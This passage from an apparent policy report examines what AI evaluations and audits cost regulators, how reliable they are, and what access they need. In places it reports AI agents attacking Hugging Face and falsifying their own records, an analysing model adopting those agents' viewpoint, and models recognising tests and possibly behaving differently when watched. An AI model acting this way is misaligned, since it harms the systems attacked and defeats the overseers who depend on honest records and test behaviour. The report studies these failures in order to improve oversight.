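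In a hacking test, the dataset might list 200 practice networks and the hidden text to retrieve from each. The solver would give the model a command line and a token limit, and the scorer would check whether the model had found the text. To test another company's model, the evaluator changes the model's name in the command. Inspect can also isolate the code that a model writes, keep requests below a developer's usage limit, and record human baselines.

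AISI released Inspect in May 2024 and has since added a collection of more than 200 ready-made evaluations. Other governments have adopted Inspect, and METR built its own testing platform on it. Apollo Research tried it for three months and then retired its own framework, because Inspect had "features which would take us months to build ourselves". *Apollo is adopting Inspect* also lists drawbacks, including less control over design decisions and a worse fit with the team's needs.

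The direct saving is modest. If an institute would otherwise need two engineers for six months to write such a framework, Inspect saves it about $350,000 once, at $195 an hour, the full cost of a senior US official. Spread over 40 evaluations, that is less than $9,000 each, or about 2% of the $408,000 cost of the example evaluation.

Serious testing also requires secure machines for running untrusted code, a system that records and limits calls to developers' models, and computing power to host models that anyone can download. AISI has published a guide to how it built these systems, including some of the code, because most teams had been building their own from scratch. An institute that follows the guide still has to pay for the machines, the tokens and the engineers who keep the systems running.

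Ready-made tests could save much more, since building tasks and setting a human baseline account for $280,000 of the $408,000. But Inspect's collection consists of open benchmarks, and models can learn the answers in training or look them up online. Test makers can guard against this by holding some tasks back. Hugging Face cites a review of 17 agent benchmarks in which seven had no held-back tasks and another five had unsuitable ones. Public tests are useful for checking equipment and comparing methods, but a regulator needs private ones to decide whether a developer has broken a rule.

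### Joint tests by governments

Institutes could share private tests without publishing them. They have some experience working together through an international network, which has published three joint exercises. In the November 2024 pilot, led by the American, British and Singaporean institutes, members tested the same model on Inspect and on another platform, Moonshot. According to NIST, they documented their methods so they could discuss how differences affected the results, and they debugged the code together.

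An exercise in February 2025 covered cybersecurity and tests in several languages. In July 2025, the network tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats. AISI's *International joint testing exercise* lists nine participants, including Japan, Kenya and the European Commission. Only three members, including the EU AI Office, ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). This division of labour could save the other members a lot of money if they trust the results.

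The United States did not take part in the July exercise. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently* (2026), which examines each institute's role, found no published exercise since then.

Even simple tests can be hard to reproduce. In *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) cite a model that scored 63.7 on a well-known set of exam questions with one piece of testing software and 48.8 with another. They also reran 14 question-and-answer benchmarks on three models to compare the scores with the official records. On one benchmark, about 92% of the scores matched, and random variation in the models' answers could explain the rest. On another, the official records for one model contained only blank answers, which had scored zero, while the rerun produced real answers. They could not compare scores on a third benchmark because the data-processing software had changed and the same instructions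 now selected different questions.

### Reusing other people's results

Hugging Face points out that a developer, a university group, an auditor and a journalist may each pay for nearly the same test of the same model. They can't reuse one another's work because most testers publish only a score.

Every Eval Ever is a common format for recording evaluation results, with a public collection of records. Each record includes the model's name, who ran the test, whether they were independent of the developer, which settings they used and how to read the score. It can also include every question and answer, or the full history of an agent's tool use. Evaluators who use Inspect can convert their logs to this format automatically.

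By May 2026, the collection held more than 200,000 results from 2,273 benchmarks. Batzner and colleagues conservatively estimate that reproducing them would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. That is a few dollars per result, but the estimate leaves out the extra cost of agent tests, repeated runs and human grading.

Many of the records lack details that a regulator would need. In 98% of them, the service or software that ran the model is unknown. On average across the 31 source formats, only 23% of records give the limit on how much the model could write. If that limit is unknown, a low score is weak evidence of safety, because a tight limit could have lowered it.

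Hugging Face claims that using each expensive result twice would save more money than all methods for shortening tests combined. That is plausible for tests in which an agent trains other models, because researchers have found no general way to shorten them. For other agent tests, using a result twice halves the cost per use, which saves no more than existing methods for shortening them.

Reuse also helps least when a regulator tests a model before release, because nobody else has tested it yet. Old results can still help the regulator choose a scaffold. On one benchmark in the collection, two scaffolds reached the same accuracy with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, but one cost less. The regulator would have to be careful when applying such findings to a new model, because on another benchmark, switching to a cheaper scaffold made one version of Claude Opus much more accurate and another less accurate.

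An auditor could spot-check a developer's own logs instead of repeating the whole test. Rerunning a random tenth of the 8,000 attempts in the example evaluation would cost $6,400 in tokens instead of $64,000. But some results would differ even if the developer had reported everything honestly, as the 92% match shows, so the auditor would need to know the normal rate of disagreement before accusing the developer of misreporting.

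### Why some tests shrink more than others

In 2022, it cost about $100,000 to run HELM, a large collection of language tests from Stanford, on 30 models. Researchers later found that they could get nearly the same ranking of models with 100 to 200 times less computing, which would cut the bill to $500 to $1,000. Others reduced a set of 14,000 exam questions to 100, with an error of about 2%.

These savings are possible because many questions reveal almost nothing about which model is better. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, estimates the chance that a model answers a question correctly as

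P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If every model is far above a question's difficulty, they all get it right, and the question doesn't help to rank them. Testers can drop such questions, along with any that merely duplicate others, and estimate the full score from the rest.

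Agent benchmarks have fewer tasks to cut. One that Hugging Face lists has 50 software problems, and another has 45 research papers. Each attempt is long and expensive, and results vary from run to run. The best method Hugging Face found keeps only the tasks that earlier agents solved 30% to 70% of the time. It reduces the cost by a factor of 2 to 3.5 and still ranks agents reliably when scaffolds change or newer agents appear.

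At best, this method would cut the cost of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard from $40,000 to about $11,000. Running everything eight times would raise that to $91,000. Larger reductions may be possible for particular tests. AISI lists a short version of the programming test FeatureBench, with 30 tasks instead of 200, that is meant to keep the same ranking.

When a test requires the agent to train models or run long experiments, evaluators usually save money by measuring less. PaperBench, which tests whether agents can reproduce research papers, has a version that costs about $4,200 instead of $9,500 because it skips running the agent's code. That version therefore can't test whether the code works.

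### Why a ranking is not enough for a verdict

Researchers judge a shortened test by whether it ranks models in the right order. A regulator needs to know whether a model is above or below a legal limit, and a test that ranks models correctly can still place one on the wrong side of that limit.

A model whose true rate of breaking into practice networks is 25% exceeds the earlier limit of 20%, so it needs a filter. In a test with 200 networks, it has about a 6% chance of scoring 20% or less and avoiding that requirement. If the regulator shortens the test by a factor of 3.5, to 57 networks, that chance rises to about 20%. The shorter test would still almost always rank this model above one that breaks into 5% of networks.

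Keeping only medium-difficulty tasks also changes the score. Suppose 20 of the 200 networks are easy, 60 are medium and 120 are hard. A model that breaks into all the easy networks, 18 medium ones and no hard ones scores 19% overall, just under the limit, but 30% on the medium networks alone. The regulator could set a different limit for the short test based on how earlier models performed, but that limit may not suit a new model with a different mix of strengths.

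Selecting tasks by past success is particularly risky when testing for new abilities, because it removes tasks that earlier models always failed. Until Claude Mythos Preview, no model had completed AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a company network. A tester using this method would have left out that simulation and missed the clearest sign that Mythos Preview was more dangerous than its predecessors.

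Short tests are safer for deciding which models need a closer look. Suppose an institute tests 40 releases a year with a test a third as long as the full one, which costs about $43,000 per model, and then gives the ten most capable models the full $128,000 test. It would spend about $3 million a year, compared with $5.1 million for giving all 40 the full test. But it would pay for both tests on those ten, the models most likely to break a rule.

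### Six days at OpenAI

AI models can read records far faster than people can. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) shows what this costs in practice. It examines the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The three investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

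They planned to spend two days at OpenAI, starting on the evening of 29 July. OpenAI invited them back twice, for two days each time, to examine more data. By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another.

The roughly 285 transcripts from the first visit contained only about 30% of the relevant activity, while the final set, after the extra visits, contained more than 90%. The investigators would have missed most of the evidence if they had stopped after the planned two days.

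METR did not charge OpenAI, but based on METR's earlier job advertisements, an evaluator in the middle of its pay range costs roughly $2,800 a working day, including overheads.

| Item | Amount | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Credits for OpenAI's models | Donated by OpenAI | About $400,000 |
| Three investigators, days on site only | 18 person-days | $50,000 |
| Three investigators, if full-time until publication on 26 August | 60 person-days | $168,000 |
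| OpenAI staff who answered questions and collected data | At least nine researchers interviewed | Unknown |

Without OpenAI's own staff time, the investigation therefore cost somewhere between $450,000 and $570,000, and computing accounted for at least 70% of that.

Having people read all the transcripts would have cost far more. METR describes most of them as very long, often many millions of tokens. If the average was 2 million, the set contained 2.6 billion tokens. A person who reads 20,000 tokens an hour would need 130,000 hours, or about 72 working years. At $150 an hour, that would cost nearly $20 million. A human team would have read a sample instead and might have missed rare events.

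The speed of the AI analysis depended on OpenAI's cooperation. OpenAI first let the investigators process up to 40 million tokens a minute, then raised the limit to 400 million. At the assumed transcript length, one pass through all the transcripts would take 65 minutes at the lower limit and under seven minutes at the higher one. The investigators made 12 such passes, each looking for a different kind of behaviour. OpenAI also had to switch off the model's cybersecurity filters, which had interfered with the analysis.

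### How well the AI investigators worked

The investigators used agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the analysis. They call these agents "often-unreliable", and the agents' results varied by task.

| Job | Result |
|---|---|
| Find who wrote each of 100 random messages | Found the exact action for 93 and the probable author of 6 more |
| Find who wrote 15 messages about the attack, using the smaller set of transcripts | Found 3; a more thorough search by OpenAI found 6 |
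| Build a method for estimating when each action happened | Median error of 12 seconds in about 139,000 checks |
| Find agents that considered alerting a human | 10 reports, of which 3 to 6 were correct |
| Find cases where agents had falsified their own records | At least 96 found, but several others missed |

The AI agents did best when the question had a definite answer that someone could check. Even then, their first search for who wrote the 15 messages found only half of the writers OpenAI later traced. That implies a detection rate of at most 50%, although with so few messages the true rate could be much higher or lower.

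An early search for deception in general missed the falsified records. The investigators found the 96 cases only after they had come across some examples and searched for that behaviour specifically. An auditor who relies on AI models to read a company's files could easily miss a kind of violation that nobody has thought to describe.

Among 1,300 transcripts, only four to seven reports of agents alerting humans were false. But real cases were so rare that these made up about half of all such reports, and a person had to check every one.

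Checking the AI agents' work became the bottleneck. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, much of it hard to follow, and often failed to highlight the most important findings. The investigators did not have time to read much of the output from several of the 12 passes. They also took a while to notice some serious errors, such as a draft chart that left out a large amount of data and a list of invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR believes that a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of these mistakes, but that people alone could not have done the work in the time available.

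The AI investigators also had a possible conflict of interest. About 5% of the agents involved in the incident ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that was analysing it, and the rest ran on an unreleased OpenAI model. METR found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, it did not make clear that an agent's conduct was malicious and deceptive. The human investigators did not catch Sol lying, but doubted that they would have noticed. An auditor could reduce this risk by using another company's model, if the developer allowed a competitor's system to process its confidential records.

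### Cheap audits and false accusations

Unreliable AI auditors could still be useful if they are cheap enough. In the inspection game, 20% of releases break the rule, and a specialist audit costs $2 million and finds half of all violations. Suppose an audit by AI alone costs $20,000 and finds a quarter of violations, but wrongly accuses one in ten compliant developers, and each false accusation costs the regulator $10 million.

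| Who does the audit | Violation rate |
|---|---|
| Specialists | 20% |
| AI alone | 17% |
| AI, with specialists checking each accusation for $500,000 | 1.4% |

Cutting the price of an audit by 99% barely reduces violations if the regulator acts on every accusation. If specialists first check the accusations and reject the false ones, the violation rate falls almost to zero. With 40 releases a year, the regulator would use AI to run 16 audits, and its specialists would check one or two accusations. Without AI, the specialists would run eight full audits.

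These figures are illustrative, and the result depends on the AI auditor finding a quarter of violations even when a developer is trying to hide them. If it found fewer than 10%, no number of audits would deter violations. A developer that knew which model the auditor used could run its own records through that model and rewrite them until the model flagged nothing. Repeating the audit with the same model might not help, because the model could make the same mistake each time.

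### What the savings add up to

The table applies these savings to the example evaluation, on the assumption that a test a third as long is good enough and that three institutes split the cost of building private tasks and setting a human baseline. It also includes the cost of having an AI model read every record once, at GPT-6 Astra's price of $10 per million input tokens.

| Item | Original cost | New cost |
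|---|---|---|
| Model use, grading and machines | $88,000 | $29,000 |
| Building tasks and setting a human baseline | $280,000 | $93,000 |
| Specialists reading records | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| AI model reading every record | – | $7,000 |
| Total | $408,000 | $169,000 |

Splitting the cost of tasks and baselines saves each institute about three times as much as shortening the test. Sharing doesn't make the work cheaper, because experts still spend the same number of hours on it, and METR's experience suggests that AI can't yet do much of it for them. Sharing also means that a leak from any one institute would spoil the test for all three.

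Using an AI model to read the records raises the cost, but it covers far more of the evidence. In 400 hours, specialists could read about 8 million tokens, roughly 1% of the records from the shortened test. The AI model would read all the records, and the specialists could spend their time checking its findings.

For a model close to the legal limit, the institute would need the full-length test, which would raise the total to about $240,000. If each attempt used $300 of tokens instead of $8, the full test would cost more than $2.5 million, even with shared tasks. Software, routine testing and a first reading of the records are getting cheaper, but long tests of the most capable models and the expert work of building tasks and confirming violations remain expensive.

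## The case that validity limits enforcement more than cost

A regulator might be unable to fine anyone even if all its evaluations were free. To punish a developer or block a release, it has to show that a test result proves a violation of the law, and some people who evaluate AI models doubt that today's results can do that. If they are right, a bigger budget would mostly buy more results that are open to the same doubt.

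Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to ensure that results are informative beyond the test settings. Anka Reuel, a Stanford doctoral researcher who works on AI evaluation, told NPR that people haven't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively. Moving from a single model to a full system, and then to a group of agents, adds sources of variation to the result.

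Gabriel Alfour makes a different complaint in a post called *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad*. According to *Evaluating AI capabilities* by Torchbearer Community, a group he co-founded, he argues that even a perfectly trustworthy warning matters only if someone has to act on it, and that no meaningful regulation yet halts a model because of a test result. This has been less true in Europe since August 2026, when the EU's AI Office gained the power to demand corrective steps and issue fines. But those powers make validity more important, because developers have much more reason to dispute a result that could lead to a fine than one with no legal effect.

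### Tests that measure something else

In 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 passed the bar exam, which American lawyers take to qualify. Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, point out that practicing law is different from passing the exam. An exam question supplies the relevant facts, for example, whereas a lawyer has to get them from a client. Running the exam a thousand times would measure exam performance more precisely without showing any more about how well the model would practice law.

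Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers, suggests asking what someone is claiming about an AI system, what they tested, and what evidence connects the two. Suppose a regulator claims that a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, and cites the model's high score on written questions about viruses. The regulator still needs evidence that amateurs with access to such answers get further in a laboratory than amateurs without them. Until someone does that study, the developer can accept the score and still deny the claim.

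### Faulty test items

A test can also target the right skill but have faulty questions. SWE-bench Verified, the set of real software bugs, was supposed to exclude such questions. Three experts had reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept the best 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported a new audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and 59.4% of the problems had serious faults. Some automatic checks required a particular function name that the instructions never mentioned, and others tested for features that the instructions didn't ask for.

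That makes 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the full set, so a model that solved only the sound ones would score at most about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, and some of that came from memorization. Every frontier model OpenAI tested could reproduce the official fix or the exact problem wording for some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another test, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited it. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, human reviewers judged 249 of its 731 public tasks to be broken, and a review led by AI agents found 200. OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken and withdrew its recommendation. The best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Even a model that solved every sound task would have to pass about a third of the broken ones to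 reach 80.3%. This may be partly because some checks were too lax and accepted incomplete repairs.

These faults also cast doubt on earlier evidence that the usual token budget is enough for SWE-Bench Pro. McFadyen and colleagues found that larger budgets added only 0.3 percentage points, but a larger budget can't help with a task whose checks reject correct answers.

Similar faults in a legal test could change the verdict. Under the earlier example rule, a model needs a filter if it breaks into more than 20% of 200 practice networks. If 16% of the networks are impossible to enter because they were set up wrongly, a model that can break into 23% of the working ones will score about 19% and won't need a filter. Lax scoring could instead push a model over the threshold when its true rate is below 20%.

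Spending more on review can fix some of these faults. If each expert needed an hour per problem at $100 an hour, the original review of SWE-bench Verified would have cost about $510,000, and the 2026 audit at least $83,000. But the expensive first review missed at least 82 faulty problems. The later auditors could see where a stronger model kept failing, which nobody could have paid to learn in 2024. OpenAI says such faults are now easier to detect because AI models can help look for them.

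### From the test to real use

Even a sound test of the right skill may poorly predict what happens in real use. Mondaq's *The "All You Need" Fallacy* cites a randomized trial by METR in which early-2025 AI models made experienced software developers slower, although such models did extremely well on isolated coding tests. Chowdhury and Kumar's *Why AI evals need to reflect the real world* gives the example of Devin, a coding agent that had impressive SWE-bench results but performed unevenly in hands-on trials.

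The METR trial is better evidence than the Devin story because random assignment rules out many other explanations. But it measured people working with an AI model, whereas the coding tests measured the model alone. The developers may have lost time writing instructions and checking answers. Models have improved greatly since then, so the trial can't be used to judge whether today's models save time. It does show that a high coding score was not enough to predict a benefit.

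There is now direct evidence that AI models can hack real systems. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and three of Anthropic's Claude models breached real organisations after a configuration error left their tests connected to the internet, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). A developer that claimed success on practice networks was irrelevant to real ones would have to explain these incidents. Regulators have no comparable evidence for biological weapons and cannot safely create it.

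### Models that recognise the test

*AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser et al., 2026) reports direct evidence that frontier models can recognize an evaluation and detect its purpose. Apollo Research warns that a model capable of deception could therefore appear harmless in tests and act differently after release. OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam wrote that models have become so aware of their situation that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in settings where they think nobody is watching.

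Selsam's statement carries weight because he works with these models, but it is an opinion, not a measurement. A model may also recognise a test and still behave as it otherwise would. Mallen told NPR there is now "pretty strong evidence" that when current AIs cheat on a task, they are not doing so for some very long-term goal.

Whether a model recognises that it is being tested matters much less when it succeeds at something dangerous. If it completes a simulated attack, it has the ability, whether or not it recognised the simulation. The possibility that it recognised the test casts doubt on failures and good behaviour, which are the results a developer would use to show that its model is safe. Repeating the test won't remove that doubt if the model can recognise every repetition.

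### What a clean result is worth

*Calibrating alignment evals* asks what the smallest misalignment is that a safety test can detect when a model passes it 97% of the time. A misaligned model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Alexa Pan's July 2026 analysis for Redwood Research focuses on the chance that an assessment would find a misaligned model if there were one. This chance is the inspection game's detection rate (s), applied to misalignment.

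Suppose that, before testing, experts put the chance that a model is misaligned at 5%. Out of 1,000 such models, 50 would be misaligned and 950 sound. If the test catches half of the misaligned ones and never accuses a sound one, 975 models pass, of which 25 are misaligned. A clean result therefore reduces the chance of misalignment from 5% to 2.6%. If the test catches 90%, only 5 of the 955 models that pass are misaligned, which is 0.5%. In general, with a prior chance m and a false alarm rate f:

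- chance of misalignment after a clean result = m(1 − s) / [m(1 − s) + (1 − m)(1 − f)]
- chance of misalignment after an alarm = ms / [ms + (1 − m)f]

| Detection rate | False alarm rate | Chance after a clean result | Chance after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 2.6% | 72% |
| 50% | 10% | 2.8% | 21% |
| 90% | 1% | 0.5% | 83% |
| 90% | 10% | 0.6% | 32% |

A regulator deciding whether to allow a release should care most about the detection rate, but one trying to prove misalignment needs a low false alarm rate. If about 5% of models are misaligned and a test catches half of them, the false alarm rate must be below 2.6% for a flagged model to be more likely misaligned than not.

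The estimate, before testing, of how likely a model is to be misaligned matters just as much, and experts disagree about it. Suppose someone thinks half of such models are misaligned, and a test catches half of the misaligned ones and never flags an aligned one. After a clean result, that person would still put the chance that the model is misaligned at 33%. Expert witnesses who start from different estimates could therefore disagree about whether the same result is reassuring.

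More tests would help if they missed different models. Four independent tests that each catch half of misaligned models would together catch 94%, and a clean result on all four would leave a 0.3% chance that the model is misaligned. But if all four miss the same models, the chance stays at 2.6%. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) identifies such correlated evidence as a difficulty in assessing safety. A model that recognises tests could pass all of them for the same reason, so a regulator might pay for four tests and learn no more than from one.

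Researchers can estimate a test's detection rate by building models with deliberate flaws and counting how many the test catches. If it catches 18 out of 20, the estimate is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from 68% to 99%. Building more models would cost more and narrow the interval, but it would not show whether planted flaws are as hard to find as accidental ones. The false alarm rate is even harder to estimate. To show with 95% confidence that it is below 2.6%, researchers would need to test about 113 sound models and get no false alarms, and they have no independent way of knowing that a frontier model is sound.

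### What a court would ask

Case law has not yet settled what an AI evaluation proves, but American courts have general rules for scientific evidence. Under the federal Daubert standard, judges consider how a method was tested, its known error rate, whether other experts have reviewed it, and what standards control its use (Justice Speakers Institute). The party offering the evidence must show that it is more likely than not reliable. Under the older Frye standard, which some state courts still use, judges ask whether the relevant experts generally accept the method.

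An evaluator with full logs could explain its procedure well, but it would have more difficulty with the error rate, for the reasons above, and with standards. Abdu and Jacobs note that experts normally agree on a technical standard, often through a recognised body, whereas AI companies design and promote many of the evaluations used to judge their own products. Some evaluators have adopted a voluntary standard called AEF-1, but an evaluator could meet it with an inaccurate test, because the standard deals with working conditions and conflicts of interest, according to NPR.

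*Artificial Intelligence as Evidence* (2023) says courts should consider both validity and reliability, which is whether a system gives consistent results in similar circumstances. The paper covers AI tools that produce evidence, but the distinction applies equally to tests of AI models. A regulator can pay to repeat an evaluation, which improves reliability, but an invalid test can give the same wrong result each time.

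Facial recognition suggests how long this uncertainty could last. Police use it widely, yet the Justice Speakers Institute says no court has put it through a rigorous Daubert analysis and admitted it as proof of identity. Police can still use a match as a lead and look for better evidence. Similarly, an AI regulator could use a worrying test result to justify a closer look at the developer's records.

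European law has made some kinds of proof easier. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), which models penalties for AI errors, cites the AI Act's requirement that high-risk systems keep automatic logs for at least six months. It also cites new product liability rules that shift the burden of proof when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. But it finds no benchmark, certified procedure or codified standard for estimating from an audit report how likely it is that an error can be proved in court. A low chance of proof weakens deterrence in much the same way as a low detection rate. The logging requirement also won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, because the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems (Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026)).

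A regulation in force since 10 August 2026 sets out how the European Commission evaluates general-purpose models and imposes fines. Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* describes the regulation's rules on choosing independent experts and the developer's rights to see the Commission's file and answer preliminary findings in writing. With that access, a developer could search the test for faulty items, much as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified.

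The proof a regulator needs should also depend on the action it wants to take. Edwin Weijdema, an executive at the data company Veeam, told Help Net Security that he expects corrective orders to outnumber major fines in the first year of EU enforcement. He thinks an order to stop using a system until someone can prove it complies may hurt a company more than a fine. Under such an order, the developer has to provide that proof, so weak tests hinder the developer instead of the regulator.

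Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, warn that demanding too much evidence before regulating can lead governments to neglect some risks, and that industries used such demands to delay action on tobacco and fossil fuels. This is a good argument for letting regulators investigate early, but a weaker one for banning a model because of a single alarm. If about 5% of models were unsound, and a test caught half of them but also flagged 10% of sound models, nearly four out of five models that a regulator stopped would be sound.

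### How much validity money can buy

Critics of AI evaluations don't generally want regulators to ignore the results. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI models, told NPR that test results are among the industry's best evidence about safety. Manheim, in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid*, treats trusting evaluations and ignoring them as separate mistakes. Regulators in other fields also act on incomplete evidence. According to a medical report quoted in *The Challenge of Evaluating AI Products in Healthcare* (Tobey, Carr and colleagues, 2026), the FDA can clear an AI tool without proof that it improves patients' health.

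Several of the remedies are expensive but well understood. Besides paying for repeated attempts, human baselines and private tasks, testers can pay trained reviewers to grade answers instead of relying on brittle automatic checks. OpenAI has done this for a test of professional work and calls it "resource-intensive, but increasingly necessary". In *The Law of Evaluation*, Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) recommend pilot projects and randomized trials, and name resources and independence as the central institutional obstacles to useful oversight. On their account, money is a large part of the validity problem, but better techniques are also needed.

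A field trial might test whether a model doubles the share of amateurs who can complete a harmless laboratory task, from 10% to 20%. It would need about 200 people with the model and 200 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If each person worked two eight-hour days at $100 an hour, the trial would cost $640,000, not including the laboratory. That is more than the $408,000 cost of the example evaluation, and the trial would cover only one model and one danger.

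A national institute could afford a few such trials a year, but their results go out of date quickly. Ho and colleagues mention a 2023 study by RAND, a research organisation, which found that help from language models did not make plans for biological attacks more viable than internet access alone did. Models have improved too much since then for the finding to show what a 2026 model would do. Extra money could pay for a new trial, but the developer might release another model before the trial finished.

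### Duties sorted by what limits enforcement

Many AI rules don't depend on what a model can do. In late August 2026, the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that more than 30 of them went to companies that had not published a detailed summary of their training data. Officials could spot the missing summaries without evaluating any models. The office has also opened an anonymous channel for engineers, contractors and other insiders to report violations, including some that no outside test may be able to find.

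The table sorts some common duties by whether the main obstacle to enforcing them is money, science or neither. It does not cover whether the checker has the legal power to get the evidence.

| Duty | How a checker could find a violation | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety plan or training-data summary | Look for the document | Neither |
| Tell users that they are talking to a machine | Use the chatbot | Neither |
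| Report serious incidents on time | Compare reports with records and insiders' accounts | Neither |
| Protect model weights from theft | Inspect the security and hire experts to attack it | Money |
| Run the tests promised in the safety plan | Read the logs and repeat a sample | Money |
| Filter hacking requests to a model that can break into networks | Test the model, then try to get round the filter | Mostly money |
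| Withhold a model that would help amateurs make biological weapons | Run trials with harmless substitutes | Money and science |
| Withhold a misaligned model | Test its behaviour and examine its internals | Science |
| Reduce catastrophic risk to an adequate level | Weigh all the evidence | Science, and the meaning of "adequate" |

For some duties, whether cost or validity limits enforcement depends on what the law requires someone to prove. A regulator can prove that a filter is weak by getting round it once, so cost is the limit, because more money buys more attempts. If the developer had to prove that nobody could get round the filter, validity would be the limit, because no number of failed attempts rules out a method that the testers haven't thought of.

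The main duties in California's SB 53 are to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, and checking compliance requires neither cheaper nor better evaluations. But the duties that are easiest to check often provide the least evidence about danger, since a company can publish an excellent plan and still release a dangerous model. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) found a similar problem in the New York court system's rules on AI tools. Officials repeatedly called for error rates and independent tests that did not exist, and relied on training, checklists and approval procedures instead. The paper calls this a category error, because following a procedure doesn't show that a tool works.

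Incident reports are more useful than most paperwork because they can show that a test was wrong. If a model passes an assessment and later causes serious harm through misaligned behaviour, the assessment missed something. Over several years, a regulator could compare these cases with the ones its tests caught to get a rough upper limit on the detection rate. The true rate could be much lower, because the count would leave out misaligned models that passed and never caused a reported incident.

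## The case that access and legal powers limit enforcement more than cost

Lawrence Chan considers short testing windows, limited access and expensive tests all "downstream" of voluntary testing, which suggests that regulators need legal powers more than larger budgets. When testing is voluntary, the developer decides how long testers stay, how fast they can run the model and which records they see. Evaluators therefore "have to stay on their good side", Chan told Axios. An inspector with a right of entry could order the developer to supply time, computing power and documents.

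If developers had to supply a safety institute with tokens, its most intensive evaluations would become much cheaper. The institute would still have to pay specialists to build tasks and read records, and undisclosed software flaws would cost as much as before.

Restricted access does more harm by lowering the detection rate. In the worked example of the inspection game, an audit costs $2 million and detects half of all violations. Suppose the audit reaches that rate only when the auditor sees all the relevant records, and the evidence of violations is spread evenly through them.

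| Share of records shown | Detection rate | Violation rate, $2 million audit | Violation rate, $1 million audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| 30% | 15% | 67% | 33% |
| 15% | 7.5% | 100% | 100% |

Cheaper audits help only if the auditor sees enough of the developer's records. If the developer shows less than a fifth of them, the average penalty is smaller than the $10 million the developer saves by breaking the rule, so it breaks the rule however little the audit costs. A developer that chooses which records to show can show far more than a fifth and still profit from breaking the rule.

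### What access, data and compute each add

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how far an auditor can make up for poor access with other resources. Their method has seven steps:

1. Choose an audit task.
2. Choose a measure of the auditor's success.
3. Build a "probe", a small neural network that plays the auditor. It takes in whatever the auditor can get from the model and gives a verdict.
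4. Choose the resources to vary, and a range of amounts for each.
5. Train and score the probe with every combination of resources.
6. Repeat this with other probe designs and keep the best score for each combination.
7. Draw curves connecting the combinations that score equally well.

They varied access, data and compute. At the lowest level of access, the probe receives only the model's answer. Higher levels add the probabilities behind the answer, then the model's hidden layers (the intermediate stages of its calculation), starting with the one nearest the output. They measured data by the number of queries or transcripts, and compute by the number of parameters in the probe.

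| Audit task | Models audited | Data | Probe size (parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate how differently a model treats two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 500 to 200,000 |
| Detect answers that the developer has swapped | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 500 to 100,000 |
| Detect lies | 4 open language models | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model | 1,200 to 30,000 |

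In the first task, the probe estimated the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups, on a scale from 0 to 1. A larger probe reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, and more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large. More access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This small effect makes sense because the difference is a property of the model's answers, which the auditor can already see.

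In the second task, a dishonest developer answers a query with the model's response to a different input, chosen to look plausible. Goyal and colleagues scored the probe by the chance that it rates a random dishonest answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With only the model's yes-or-no prediction, the probe scored about 0.5 however much data or compute it had. Access to the raw score behind the prediction added 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer added 0.06, the first added 0.05, and the middle one added almost nothing. After about 100 queries, more queries helped little.

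For detecting lies, access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised the probe's score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035 with 3,000 transcripts. The value of access also varied by model. Using only the text of the replies, the probe scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral's model, so an access rule based on tests of Gemma could be too weak for Mistral's model.

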